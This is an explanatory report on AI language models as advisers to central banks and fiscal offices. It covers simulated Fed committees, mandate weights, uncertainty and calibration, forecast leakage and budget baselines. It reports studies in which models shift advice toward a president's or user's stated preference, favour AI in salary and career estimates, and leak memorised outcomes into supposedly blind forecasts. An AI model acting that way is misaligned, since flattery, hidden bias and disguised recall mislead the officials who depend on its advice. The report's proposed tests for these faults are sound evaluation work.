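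Kazinnik and Sinclair simulated 218 Fed meetings, from February 2000 to June 2026. The simulated rate missed the real one by an average of 8.3 basis points. This error is small partly because the Fed usually leaves the rate alone, and a forecast of no change every time would have missed by 12.6. At the 74 meetings where the Fed changed the rate, the simulation's average error was 12.8 basis points, against 37.0 for the no-change forecast. Its largest errors mostly came from understating big moves in either direction, such as the rises of 2022 and the emergency cut of March 2020, which suggests caution more than a dovish lean.

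Before each meeting, the simulation received the actual rate and statement from the previous meeting, which kept its errors from building up. Commenting on an earlier version in *Discussion of FOMC in Silico*, European Central Bank economist Holm-Hadulla (2026) noted that accuracy was much lower in a test without these inputs. GPT-4o can also reproduce most of the decisions from its training data, though the errors were similar for meetings after its training ended.

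The record of genuine forecasts is still short. In April 2026 Kazinnik and Sinclair recorded predictions of a cut that month and a rise in June, but the Fed held the rate both times. After correcting the program, they predicted in their July paper a rate of 3.58 percent for that month's decision, 4 basis points from the middle of the range the Fed kept.

*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the named members with three typical ones derived from groups of similar past policymakers. An "economist" agent drafts a dovish, a neutral and a hawkish option, and the three members debate them and vote. The best version correctly predicted 15 of the 16 decisions in 2023 and 2024. It also predicted every decision correctly in a 2018 test set, on which an earlier simulation, MiniFed, had scored 75 percent. However, the agents also saw the odds implied by financial markets, which may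 explain some of this accuracy.

All these scores measure how well a program imitates the Fed, which is different from advising it well. A perfect imitation would have waited as long as the Fed did to respond to the inflation of 2021.

### Six basis points for a new mandate

Kazinnik and Sinclair then tested how changing the members of their simulated committee affected its response to *stagflation*, with unemployment rising from 4.3 to 5.4 percent while core inflation stayed above 3 percent. With its actual 2026 members, the committee cut the interest rate by 66 basis points over four meetings. With four of the twelve replaced by well-known hawks from the past, it raised the rate by 43 basis points. With four well-known doves instead, it cut the rate by 124, a gap of 168 basis points between the two altered committees.

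In another experiment, Kazinnik and Sinclair changed the mandate. At nine meetings during the inflation surge of 2021 and 2022, a committee with an inflation-only mandate set the rate about 6 basis points higher than one with the dual mandate. They conclude that appointments matter far more than the wording of the law.

The two figures are not directly comparable. The 168 points separate committees tilted in opposite directions after four meetings, while the 6 points are an average for one meeting. If the mandate's effect accumulated at the same rate at each meeting, it would come to about 24 points after four. Economic conditions also differed. Under stagflation the Fed's goals conflict, so λ matters a great deal. During much of the surge, high inflation was the main problem, and both mandates called for higher rates. Even allowing for these differences, the mandate's effect looks small.

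One explanation is that the simulation is right about the Fed. Kazinnik and Sinclair point out that the Fed moves gradually, which limits how much any objective can change a single decision. The Congressional Research Service also thought a single mandate might not have made the Fed act sooner in 2021. Real policymakers have held their views for decades, and a new statute might not change them much.

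The other explanation is that GPT-4o imitates the people described in its prompts and gives the mandate little weight. The prompts that Kazinnik and Sinclair published make this plausible. Each agent is given a philosophy, concerns and an approach to rates, and is told to base its recommendation on its "established policy stance". All the agents see the same economic data, so any difference between a hawkish committee and a dovish one must start with the descriptions. Holm-Hadulla pointed out that real members also get their information from different sources.

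The agents' reasoning supports this second explanation. The agent playing Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, justified a higher rate partly by citing "My hawkish stance, informed by my professional background". It gave its label as a reason, whereas a real hawk would talk about prices. The simulated Warsh's preferred rate also depended on how the prompt described him. In earlier drafts, with a simpler description, he sided with the doves, who wanted a rate of about 3.4 percent. A fuller description moved him to 3.64 percent, in the middle of the committee. Rewriting his profile therefore changed his preferred rate by about a quarter point, roughly four times the effect of rewriting the law.

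Rerunning the stagflation scenario with the hawkish and dovish committees under an inflation-only mandate could help to separate the two explanations. Hawks and doves differ mainly in how much weight they give employment, and this mandate gives it none. If the agents were applying the mandate, the 168-point gap should shrink sharply, leaving only their disagreements about how the economy works. If the gap barely changed, the agents would be following their hawkish or dovish descriptions instead of the mandate.

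The researchers should then repeat the test with the names and biographies removed, and again with no descriptions at all. If removing the descriptions raised the effect of the mandate from 6 basis points to, say, 60, that would mean GPT-4o can follow a mandate but the descriptions had outweighed it. If the effect stayed small, the Fed's habit of moving gradually could still be the reason, so the test should also ask each agent where the rate ought to be in two years. A model that gave the same answer under every mandate would be unsuitable as an adviser, even if it predicted votes well.

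Simulations cannot show how real officials would respond to a new law. To learn that, researchers could study what New Zealand's policymakers did after the country gave its central bank an employment goal in 2019 and after it removed the goal in 2023, then compare their decisions with those of simulated policymakers.

### A president's demand

Kazinnik and Sinclair also tested political pressure. In a simulation of the July 2026 meeting, the president demanded a rate 100 basis points below the current one. In one version, only the chair was under pressure, and the program moved the chair's proposal part or all of the way to the president's figure. This had no detectable effect on the final rate, because the other members voted the proposal down and the rate defaulted to the committee's median.

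The simulation's rules explain much of that result. Once a majority rejects a proposal, the median takes over automatically, however far the chair has moved. An adviser that drafts options for a committee faces no such check, because members can't vote down a change they don't know about.

In another version, every agent knew about the president's demand. The message contained no new economic information, yet the committee set the rate about 10 basis points lower than under private pressure. When the president instead demanded a rise of 100 basis points, the committee moved up by 11.5 basis points. Two other wordings of the demand for a cut had similar effects. Since the agents moved about a tenth of the way toward the demand in either direction, a preference for low rates can't explain the shift. Kazinnik and Sinclair suggest that the president's number gave the members a point to coordinate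 on.

This resembles flattery, the tendency of language models to agree with whoever is talking to them. It isn't clear evidence of flattery, because the agents were playing officials, and real officials may also defer to a president. An ordinary adviser would not be playing a role, and its user would usually be a policymaker with a known opinion, so a 10 percent shift would be serious. If a chair mentioned favouring a half-point rate rise before asking for advice, an adviser that would otherwise recommend no change might recommend a rise of 5 basis points. That is too small to change a decision by itself, but similar shifts in a summary, a forecast and a set of options could add up.

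The results also depend on how the researchers describe the pressure. An earlier version of the simulation told the agents that the chair had little authority left and that members hoping for promotion should consider their careers. Summarising that version, Holm-Hadulla reports dovish shifts driven by career concerns, and more polarised views. Agents told to worry about their careers will tend to do so, which reveals little about the model's own leanings.

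A central bank could easily check its adviser for flattery. Staff would submit the same briefing request three times, once with no opinion in it, once with a remark that the chair favours a rate rise, and once with a remark that the chair favours a cut. The facts, forecasts and range of options in the briefings should be the same each time. Staff could also test framing by describing one forecast as "94 percent of workers keep their jobs" and then as "6 percent are out of work". Chupilkin's finding of loss aversion gives reason to expect different responses.

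### A lean towards AI

Language models also tend to favour AI itself. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for advice on what to study, which career to choose, what business to start and where to invest. AI appeared in 75 percent of the lists of five recommendations, usually in first place. It was in nearly every list about study and start-ups, but in only 41 percent of those about investment. These figures alone don't prove bias, because AI may often have been a good recommendation.

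The evidence on salaries is stronger. Trabelsi and colleagues asked the models to estimate pay from real American job records. The models overestimated salaries by 11.0 percent for AI jobs and by 3.5 percent for closely matched other jobs, and all 11 overestimated AI jobs by more. The researchers then swapped only the job titles. An AI title raised the estimate by about 10 percent, although the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7 percent more.

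A bias similar to the one Trabelsi and colleagues found could affect a rate decision, though they did not test economic policy. If AI makes workers more productive, the economy can grow faster without causing inflation. Kazinnik and Sinclair describe Warsh as believing that productivity gains from AI justify rate cuts. An adviser that overestimated those gains would also overestimate the economy's spare capacity and recommend a rate that was too low. A budget office using the same adviser would forecast too much growth and tax revenue.

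Checking λ would not reveal this bias to either institution, because the bias affects the forecast, not the weights. As a better check, a central bank could adapt the title swap by giving its adviser two copies of a report on a wave of investment, with the same costs and expected output, one describing the projects as AI data centres and the other as chemical plants. Some difference between the resulting forecasts might be justified, since data centres may help other industries more, but the adviser should be able to explain it in terms economists can examine.

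### Setting λ by prompt or by training

The simplest way to give an adviser a weight is to write it into the prompt. Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa (2025) tried something similar in *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs*, using words instead of numbers. They gave agents running on GPT-4o mini a stance and the information available before each of 60 past Fed meetings. "Strong hawkish" agents were told to put inflation first and support aggressive rate rises, and "strong dovish" agents were told to put recovery first and support rate cuts. The table shows their answers before any discussion.

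| Stance in the prompt | Raise | Hold | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong hawkish | 55% | 37% | 8% |
| Neutral | 25% | 65% | 10% |
| Strong dovish | 25% | 53% | 22% |

The hawkish instruction more than doubled the share of rises, but the dovish one left that share unchanged, and the strong doves still chose a rise slightly more often than a cut. This may be partly because the prompt asked the agents to predict the Fed's decision, and a dove can expect a rise without favouring one. After the agents had seen one another's answers, the strong doves chose a rise in only 4 of the 60 cases and a hold in 46. A committee that let a dovish adviser confer with other models might therefore get advice closer to the consensus.

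"Strong dovish" also doesn't correspond to any particular λ. To test whether an adviser follows a numerical λ, a central bank could ask it Svensson's kind of question about the earlier outcomes P (less unemployment) and Q (less inflation). The two rank equally at a λ of about 0.5, so an adviser told to use 0.25 should choose Q and one told to use 1 should choose P. With enough such pairs, staff can find the weight at which the adviser's choices switch and compare it with the weight in the prompt.

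An adviser might pass this test by doing the arithmetic and still ignore λ when it writes a briefing. The bank should therefore hide the same trade-offs in realistic requests, including some about supply shocks, where λ matters most. It should also add details that the mandate excludes, such as a forecast of higher emissions when the adviser's only goals are inflation and employment. If these details change the advice, the instruction has not fully replaced the model's original leanings.

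Training can change those leanings more deeply. The Manhattan Institute report notes that fairly cheap *fine-tuning*, or further training on a small set of examples, can move a model to the left, centre or right. Two models tuned this way, Leftwing GPT and Rightwing GPT, made policy recommendations that mostly matched their intended politics. But political position is a crude substitute for λ, because a model trained on conservative writing to make it tougher on inflation would probably also pick up views on taxes, welfare and immigration that don't belong in a rate briefing.

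A bank could instead fine-tune a model on thousands of pairs like P and Q, with the right answers calculated from the chosen λ. This would target the weight directly. But the bank would have to retrain the model whenever the committee changed λ, or keep a separate version for each member, while with a prompt it would only have to edit one line.

The most reliable method is to keep λ out of the language model. The model would help forecast inflation and unemployment and estimate the effects of a rate change, and an ordinary program would enter those figures and each member's λ into the loss function. The weights would then be the ones the members chose, and anyone could check the calculation. Any lean in the model's forecasts would remain. If the model overestimated inflation by one point, the program would still recommend a rate rise of 0.9 points to the member with a λ of 1, when it should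 have recommended almost no change.

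## How an adviser should handle uncertainty

A program that combines a model's forecast with each member's λ returns an exact interest rate, although nobody knows the inputs exactly. The worked example can show how much this matters. Each point added to the policy rate lowers inflation by 0.3 points, so closing the 1.7-point gap would take a rise of about 5.7 points if we ignore employment.

That figure could mislead a committee for several reasons, and honest advice would differ for each. The data may be wrong, so that inflation isn't 1.7 points too high. A rate rise may have a stronger or weaker effect than the estimate. The whole model of the economy may be wrong. Or the committee may disagree about the objective and not want to close the whole gap.

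### Doubts about the data and doubts about the goal

In August 2026 Warsh put inflation at 3.7 percent over twelve months and 4.1 percent over six. With the six-month figure, the gap is 2.1 points and the same arithmetic gives a rise of 7 points instead of 5.7. To see whether the measures agreed, Warsh split the price index into its 199 components and found that 54 percent had risen by more than 3 percent in a year, compared with 32 percent in the two decades before the pandemic. He concluded that the measures were imperfect but broadly consistent. An adviser could likewise give several measures with their dates, say whether they agree, and point out any disagreement large enough to change the decision.

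A language model can add errors of its own by recalling a figure from training when it should look it up. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) studied how models recall American economic data. According to *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026), the models in that study returned a mix of early and revised figures for GDP growth. An adviser should therefore take its figures from a dated official file. Some quantities are not in any file. Warsh pointed out that officials observe only economic activity and have to infer what the economy could supply, so an adviser should give a range for the output gap.

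Errors in the data need not change the decision. If the true gap is 1.7 plus an error with mean zero and variance *v*, the expected squared miss after a rise of *x* points is (1.7 − 0.3*x*)² + *v*. The bank cannot affect *v*, so 5.7 points is still the best rise, provided the error is unrelated to how strongly policy works. The committee should still know how large *v* is, so that it is readier to change course when revised data arrive.

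When an adviser is unsure about the objective, it should ask the members which λ to use or show them the λ at which its recommendation switches. If it put probabilities on λ as well, only the average λ would affect the recommendation, because the loss is linear in λ. In the earlier two-objective example, equal odds on 0.25 and 2 would lead to almost no change in the rate, which suits neither a hawk nor a dove. Nor will any future data reveal which λ was correct.

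### Why doubt about the effect calls for a smaller move

In 1967 the economist William Brainard studied what a policymaker should do when the strength of the policy itself is uncertain. Let *g* be the gap, and let β be the true effect of one point on the policy rate, with mean *b* and variance *s*². After a rise of *x* points, the expected squared miss is

E[(*g* − β*x*)²] = (*g* − *bx*)² + *s*²*x*²

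The first part is the square of the miss the bank expects. The second is uncertainty that the bank creates by acting, and doubling the rise makes it four times as large. A slightly bigger rise reduces the first part at a rate of 2*b*(*g* − *bx*) and increases the second at a rate of 2*s*²*x*. The bank should stop where these are equal:

*b*(*g* − *bx*) = *s*²*x*

*x* = *b* × *g* / (*b*² + *s*²)

With *b* = 0.3, a standard deviation *s* of 0.15 and a gap of 1.7, the best rise is 0.51 / 0.1125, or 4.5 points instead of 5.7. On average this leaves inflation about 0.3 points above target, but it cuts the expected squared miss from 0.72 to 0.58. The bank should move less when the effect is less certain, and if *s* were as large as *b*, it should make only half the rise given by the simple calculation.

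The adviser should explain this reasoning, because caution can look like a preference for one objective over another. Anyone who inferred λ from a rise of 4.5 points in the two-objective example would get about 0.06 and might suspect the adviser of protecting jobs. If inflation were below target, the same caution would produce a smaller cut and make the adviser look hawkish.

### When the worst case calls for a bolder move

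Brainard's formula requires probabilities. Suppose the bank has two models of the economy. In one, raising the rate by one point lowers inflation by 0.15 points, and in the other, by 0.45 points. If the staff think the models equally likely, the mean and standard deviation are the same as before, and the best rise is still 4.5 points. But the staff may have no good basis for assigning probabilities. *Robust control* doesn't require them, because it chooses the policy whose worst result across all the models is least bad.

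| Rise in the policy rate | Inflation gap if the effect is 0.15 | Inflation gap if the effect is 0.45 | Average squared miss at equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 points | 1.02 too high | 0.34 too low | 0.58 |
| 5.7 points | 0.85 too high | 0.85 too low | 0.72 |

Brainard's rise does better on average, but it leaves inflation more than a point too high if policy is weak. The larger rise limits the worst miss to 0.85 points, so an adviser using robust control would recommend 5.7.

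It can recommend more than that if the committee fears that inflation will cause further inflation. Suppose the effect of policy is known to be 0.3 and the main forecast of the gap is 1.7. The most optimistic model puts the gap at 1.5, while a model in which wages rise in response to prices puts it at 2.9. The bank minimizes its worst possible miss by aiming at the midpoint, 2.2, which takes a rise of 7.3 points. A few members of the Federal Open Market Committee reasoned similarly in July 2026, arguing that moving early would help avoid steeper rises later.

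The weakness of robust control is that the most extreme models determine the answer, however unlikely they are. Adding a model with a gap of 3.9 would raise the recommendation to 9 points. Whoever chooses the models therefore has as much influence as whoever sets λ. An adviser should name the models, give rough odds where it has grounds for them, and show both the average-case and worst-case answers.

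### The cost of treating estimates as certain

Economists often put their best estimates into a policy calculation as if they were the truth. Kitagawa and Martinalli compared this "plug-in" method with a Bayesian rule, which takes account of the whole range of values that the data support. They measured *regret*, the extra loss from not knowing the true values. In simulations based on American monetary policy, the plug-in method's median expected regret was almost 8 times that of the Bayesian rule when the central bank surprised the public each period, and 3 times when the bank announced its path in advance. The Bayesian rule also did better in at least 95 percent of the simulated economies.

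These simulated economies came from the same estimates that the Bayesian rule used, so the rule probably performed better in them than it would in a real economy, which could differ from all the simulated ones. Kitagawa and Martinalli also take the weights and targets as given, so their results don't account for uncertainty about the objective.

They also applied both methods to the start of 2006, using data up to the end of 2005. If policy came as a surprise, both methods recommended much higher rates than the Fed set, though the Bayesian path was smoother. If the Fed announced its plans, the Bayesian rule recommended a moderate tightening followed by easing, while the plug-in path changed shape and even direction. A committee relying only on the plug-in method could have received opposite recommendations depending on a technical assumption about whether the Fed announced its plans.

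Any such rule still depends on the past being a good guide. Warsh doubted in August that the Fed could yet rely on a Taylor rule. He also thought that using forecasts to illustrate how the Fed would respond works "better in the lab than in the field". His doubts apply to Brainard's formula too, because the bank has to estimate *s* from history. If AI changes how firms set prices or hire, the true uncertainty could be much larger than the estimate. A formula is still useful as a check, since members who reject its result can say which input they dispute.

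### Forecasts that a model may remember

A central bank would normally check a forecaster's record before relying on its forecasts. This test can be worthless for a language model, because the model's training data may include the outcomes. For example, a model asked to predict 2022 inflation from 2021 data may reproduce a figure from its training data.

In *ChatMacro*, a San Francisco Fed working paper, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) measured the difference. Every hour from 13 May 2024 to 30 June 2025, they asked GPT-4 Turbo to forecast American inflation for the current month and the next twelve, before any of those figures were known. They also asked for forecasts for dates back to January 2019, telling the model to use no information from after each date. The table compares the model's estimates of current inflation with those of the Cleveland Fed.

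| Period | GPT-4 Turbo's squared error relative to the Cleveland Fed's | Wrong direction, GPT-4 Turbo | Wrong direction, Cleveland Fed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 to April 2023, before the likely end of training | 2.2 times | 24% | 18% |
| May 2023 to April 2024, after training but asked in hindsight | 12.8 times | 67% | 8% |
| May 2024 to June 2025, in real time | 7.3 times | 54% | 15% |

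GPT-4 Turbo's squared error was smaller in real time than in the first period, but inflation had become much steadier and easier to predict. In real time, the model did much worse relative to the Cleveland Fed than it had before, and it got the direction of change wrong more than half the time.

One of GPT-4 Turbo's inflation forecasts looks very much like a leak of later data. When asked to forecast inflation a year ahead as of May 2021, the model answered 8.6 percent in 17.5 percent of its replies. Inflation had not exceeded 5 percent in the previous ten years, but in May 2022 it was 8.5 percent. The model also listed plausible sources for its forecasts, but Alam and colleagues found no significant correlation between the sources it cited and the numbers it gave. A list of references is therefore poor evidence of how a model reached a figure.

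Eliseev and Seleznev, of Russia's central bank, devised a way to test for this problem without waiting for new data. They gave a model the latest interest rate, growth and inflation, told it to use no knowledge from the last three years, and asked for a forecast one year ahead. Then they repeated the request with the same figures but changed the date to February 2030. A model that followed the instruction should give much the same forecasts both times.

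The test covered 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version, and was run on Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1. All three models failed for interest rates, inflation and growth. The largest differences came around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic of 2020. Given the figures for November 2008 with their true date, the models mostly interpreted them as the start of a recession. With the 2030 date, they put more emphasis on the risk of inflation.

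DeepSeek's explanations for 2008 often looked sound and mentioned no later events, so an official reading one on its own would have had little reason to suspect a leak. The leak appeared only in the comparison with the fake date. Failing the test doesn't prove that a model remembers the outcome, because some models may just be sensitive to dates. Eliseev and Seleznev checked for this and found some sensitivity, including a seasonal pattern in Qwen3's growth forecasts, but too little to explain most of the differences.

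A model that passes every test for leaks could still perform better on past data than it will in use. Its training data includes background on past dates, such as speeches, policy measures and medical reports from the period. It will have much less information about next year unless someone supplies it. Searching the web may not be enough. When Alam and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo search results, its forecasts moved more but did not necessarily become more accurate.

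It is harder to establish how much memory improves a forecast. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested models by giving them only a date and asking whether growth in that quarter was above or below 2 percent. Six of seven modern models did better than models trained only on text from before the period. But when the models read Fed documents to forecast GDP, any advantage from memory was a few percent of the typical error, and the test could reliably detect only differences of about 9 percent or more. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-4o's errors in simulating Fed votes were similar for votes before and after its training ended, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit from memory. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend testing for memory directly, since economic data arrive too slowly for forecast errors to reveal it.

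The fairest test is to have AI estimate figures before they are published. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI agents with web search this way on 16 American indicators from December 2025 to May 2026. Overall, GPT-5 tied with Bloomberg's survey of professional economists, a much better result than GPT-4 Turbo's. The agents did well on production and housing, but most trailed the economists on consumer demand and inflation. The overall score weights each indicator by how strongly it moves share prices, so a central bank should look at the results for inflation and jobs separately.

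In July and August 2026, Zhao and colleagues also tested a team of agents, with one agent directing a researcher and an independent checker. The team scored slightly above the economists, while a single agent using the same model scored below them. The single agent departed too far from the consensus and got the direction right only 38 percent of the time, whereas the team departed much less and got it right 54 percent of the time. Brainard's logic applies here too, since a forecaster unsure of its own information should make smaller adjustments.

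### Calibration, and when to give no answer

Brainard's formula also shows why an adviser's confidence matters. If the true standard deviation is 0.15 but the adviser reports 0.05, the recommended rise becomes 5.5 points instead of 4.5. That is nearly as large as the plug-in answer, yet the committee would be told that the adviser had allowed for uncertainty.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Recent results vary widely by subject and by model. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model gave itself an average 62 percent chance of resolving each of 87 open mathematical conjectures, but resolved 10 percent of them. In football, *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found that the average probabilities from seven model versions broadly matched the results. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM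 Forecasting Agents* (2026) reports that frontier agents made similar predictions but differed sharply in calibration.

Economic questions probably fall somewhere between football and open conjectures. Monthly inflation, like football, has a long record of similar cases, while a financial crisis or the effect of a new technology does not. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which frontier models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market, and mostly did worse than using the historical frequency. A central bank should therefore test an adviser's calibration on the kinds of questions the bank will ask.

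Poorly calibrated probabilities can still be informative. In the study of conjectures, the model resolved 6 of the 26 problems to which it gave at least a 70 percent chance, but only 3 of the other 61. A bank with enough records could correct for such overconfidence by replacing the stated probability with the observed frequency. If only 14 of 20 events that an adviser rated at 90 percent happen, the adviser is almost certainly overconfident, but at one such forecast per FOMC meeting, the bank would need two and a half years to collect 20.

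Sometimes the adviser should give no answer. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs *c* and silence is worth nothing. Answering then pays only if the chance *p* of being right satisfies

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If the penalty for a wrong answer is three times the reward for a correct one, the adviser should answer only when it is more than 75 percent sure. A bank that scores its adviser only on correct answers will encourage it to guess, because wrong answers carry no penalty. The bank should set the penalty itself, and it may want different penalties for different tasks, since a wrong date in a background note does less harm than a wrong inflation figure in the summary for a vote.

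The software around the adviser also has to recognise when the adviser has declined to answer, and a rate briefing should mark that answer as missing. In the fake date tests, Qwen3 in particular sometimes replied that it had too little data, and some of these refusals came with a forecast of 0.0, which a spreadsheet would treat as a prediction of no inflation. Arunkumar and colleagues built a filter that puts each question to a model in three wordings and abstains if the answers point in different directions. The filter records an abstention as zero, which could look like a neutral reading of the Fed's stance, though it also keeps the three original scores.

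When a committee has to decide despite the uncertainty, a partial answer is more useful than silence. If an adviser can't say whether inflation will fall by March, it can still give a range for inflation, explain what makes the question hard, and name the next data release that would help answer it.

### Point forecasts, fan charts and scenarios

A *point forecast* gives one number, such as 2.6 percent inflation next year. It is easy to remember and to check afterwards, but it leaves out how wrong it might be. A *fan chart* shows this with bands around the central path that widen into the future. The Bank of England began publishing fan charts for inflation in 1996.

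In his 2024 review, Bernanke recommended that the Bank of England drop its fan charts. He thought they conveyed little that the Bank could not explain more directly, and he wanted it to publish alternative scenarios alongside its main forecast. A fan chart combines doubts about the data, the effect of policy and the model into one width, so a reader can't tell what would push inflation towards the edge. The centre of the chart can also mislead. For example, a forecaster might expect unemployment of about 4 percent if an investment boom lasts and 6 percent if it collapses. A fan chart centred on 5 percent would highlight an outcome that the forecaster expects in neither case.

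A *scenario* describes one way that events could unfold and what would follow from it. In November 2026 Warsh said that Fed staff had begun to produce scenarios for AI's effects on the economy. Stan (2026), in *Kevin Warsh says Fed staff are modelling AI from boom to slowdown*, describes three:

- AI raises productivity, workers and investors share the gains, and the economy stays close to full employment.
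- Growth is again above average, but AI replaces workers and unemployment rises.
- AI disappoints investors, share prices fall, and a slowdown raises unemployment before the economy recovers without the productivity gains.

*Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Warsh called these contingencies "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" and said that many other outcomes were possible, probably including the one that will prove most accurate. This description is honest, since nobody has a record of similar cases from which to calculate the odds. But a committee can't weigh scenarios without some idea of how likely they are, and members will supply their own odds if the adviser gives none. People also tend to find a detailed story more convincing than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less likely. An adviser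 could give rough probability ranges, such as "between 10 and 30 percent", and list early signs that would distinguish one scenario from another.

Bernanke and Warsh differ over what scenarios are for. Bernanke wanted the Bank of England to use them partly to show the public how policy might respond to different events. Warsh, a critic of forward guidance, is wary of that, and his November speech did not discuss the Fed's next steps on rates. His objection applies less to a confidential briefing, where an adviser could calculate a suitable rate for each scenario without committing anyone to it. Members could see whether one decision works tolerably well in every scenario or whether they have to bet on a single scenario.

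The choice of scenarios can also slant advice. Warsh did not mention inflation in the speech, although many of his colleagues blamed the construction of data centres for faster price rises, as Rugaber (2026) reported in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*. Spending on AI does not push up prices in any of the three scenarios, as Warsh described them. A committee that planned only for these scenarios would have no plan for the price rises that worried many of its members. An adviser could find such gaps by checking the scenarios against the mandate, making sure that at least one has inflation too high, one has it too low, and one has both inflation and unemployment too high.

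## Budget offices and finance ministries: loyalty and impartiality

Members of a rate-setting committee share goals set by law and disagree about how to weigh them, but parties in a budget dispute often have different goals, such as lower taxes or better-funded schools, and no statute ranks these. A finance ministry's advisers therefore help the elected government carry out its programme, while advisers in an independent budget office, or *fiscal council*, must not favour any party's programme.

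In Britain, HM Treasury and the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) both published reports on 28 October 2026. The Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) has chapters titled "Good growth in every postcode" and "Hope for the future", but the summary of the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) begins with the judgement that the country's economic and fiscal position "remains very challenging". In the United States, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) makes no policy recommendations and serves every committee of Congress, according to CBO's *The Congressional Budget Office’s Mission* (2026).

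### One question, two proper answers

Suppose a government wants to offer free childcare to all two-year-olds, at a cost of £4 billion a year. An official in the finance ministry and an analyst in the budget office each ask the same AI model to brief them on the plan.

| Part of the briefing | In the finance ministry | In the budget office |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Accepts the government's aim | Takes no view |
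| Cost | £4 billion a year | £4 billion a year |
| Design | Proposes cheaper or simpler versions | Costs the version submitted |
| Arguments | Drafts the best honest case and warns of weak points | Describes the main effects, welcome or not |
| A rival party's plan | Helps the minister answer it | Would cost it by the same method |

The estimated cost of a policy should be the same in briefings for the finance ministry and the budget office, because the ministry's adviser owes loyalty to the government's aims, not to its hopes about the figures. A flattering estimate would also do the minister little good, since the budget office may challenge it. British departments draft the costings for a budget, and in autumn 2026 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) asked for changes to many of them or more information about them.

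A ministry's adviser has to switch loyalties when the minister changes. When the OBR briefed an incoming Chancellor in July 2026, it had no reason to change its forecast for the new minister. But a Treasury adviser that had spent months refining the previous minister's plans would have needed new instructions, and staff would have had to check that none of the old priorities remained in its stored notes.

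An impartial office can still help politicians. CBO gives members of Congress confidential estimates while they draft bills, so that they can revise the drafts. An AI adviser could do the same, provided it would help the other party's members equally well.

Staff can test an AI adviser for both loyalty and impartiality. In a budget office, they could submit the same proposal twice, attributed first to the government and then to the opposition, and check that the estimates match. They could also submit a tax rise and an equal tax cut, to see whether the adviser assumes that people respond strongly to one and hardly at all to the other. In a finance ministry, they could change the government priorities they give the adviser and check that its recommendations change but its costings stay the same.

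### The baseline

Even an adviser that passes these tests relies on conventions that affect the parties differently. A costing is the difference between what the government would spend or collect with a policy and without it. The amount without it is the *baseline*, and someone has to decide what "without it" means.

CBO's baseline mostly follows current law, but the Deficit Control Act of 1985 requires exceptions. CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) estimates their effect on the January 2025 baseline, which covers 2026 to 2035. CBO had to assume that most large programmes would continue after they expired, which added $1.8 trillion to spending. It also had to assume that Social Security and highway funds would pay in full after running out of money, which added $1.7 trillion. Assuming that certain expiring taxes would be extended added $0.4 trillion to revenue. Together these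 assumptions increased the projected deficit by $3.1 trillion, before interest.

Food assistance for people on low incomes accounts for $1.1 trillion of that. A bill that only renewed the programme would cost nothing measured against the baseline, but $1.1 trillion measured against the law as written. The baseline assumes that an expiring income-tax cut will end, because the exception for taxes covers only excise taxes that go to trust funds, so renewing the cut counts as a cost. People who care more about one of these policies than the other may well think the rule unfair, but Congress wrote it, and an adviser has no authority to replace it. For programmes that the baseline extends, CBO typically reports the cost both ways, and an AI adviser should too.

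CBO has another convention for regulations that the administration has proposed but not finalised. It typically includes half of their estimated effect in its baseline, because they may not take effect. An AI system that estimated the odds case by case might be more accurate, but each estimate would be a judgement about whether a particular president will follow through, which an impartial office would find hard to defend. CBO's cruder rule may be preferable even if it is less accurate, because it treats every administration alike.

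### The time horizon and the discount rate

CBO's standard cost estimates cover ten years, and the OBR's main forecast covers five. Some policies cost money at once and pay off much later. A health programme, for example, might cost $10 billion now and save $25 billion in thirty years. To compare the two sums, analysts divide the later one by (1 + *r*)³⁰, where *r* is the *discount rate*, the annual rate at which they reduce the value of future money.

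| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Ten-year window | Costs $10 billion |
| Thirty years, no discounting | Saves $15 billion |
| Thirty years, discounted at 2 percent | Saves $3.8 billion |
| Thirty years, discounted at 4 percent | Costs $2.3 billion |

The programme saves money if the discount rate is below about 3.1 percent. An adviser that reported the result for only one discount rate could make the programme look like a bargain or a waste without getting any fact wrong.

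CBO can estimate effects beyond ten years if Congress asks. According to Bureaucracy Times' *A 30-Year Savings Estimate That Counts for Nothing, by Design* (2026), a bill that was due for a House vote in November 2026 would let Congress request thirty-year estimates for preventive health care, but only as supplementary information that could not be used to enforce budget rules. The restriction has some merit, because savings thirty years away are easy to promise and most of the people promising them will have left office by then.

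Discount rates also affect the estimated cost of government loans. The Federal Credit Reform Act requires budget analysts to discount repayments at the government's own borrowing rate. A *fair-value* estimate uses a higher rate, which includes the premium private lenders would charge for risk. Suppose the government lends $100 billion and expects $150 billion back in ten years. Discounted at 4 percent, the loan earns about $1 billion in today's money, and at 6 percent it loses $16 billion. Couchman (2025), writing for the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, urged the House Budget Committee to have CBO supplement its estimates under the Act with fair-value estimates.

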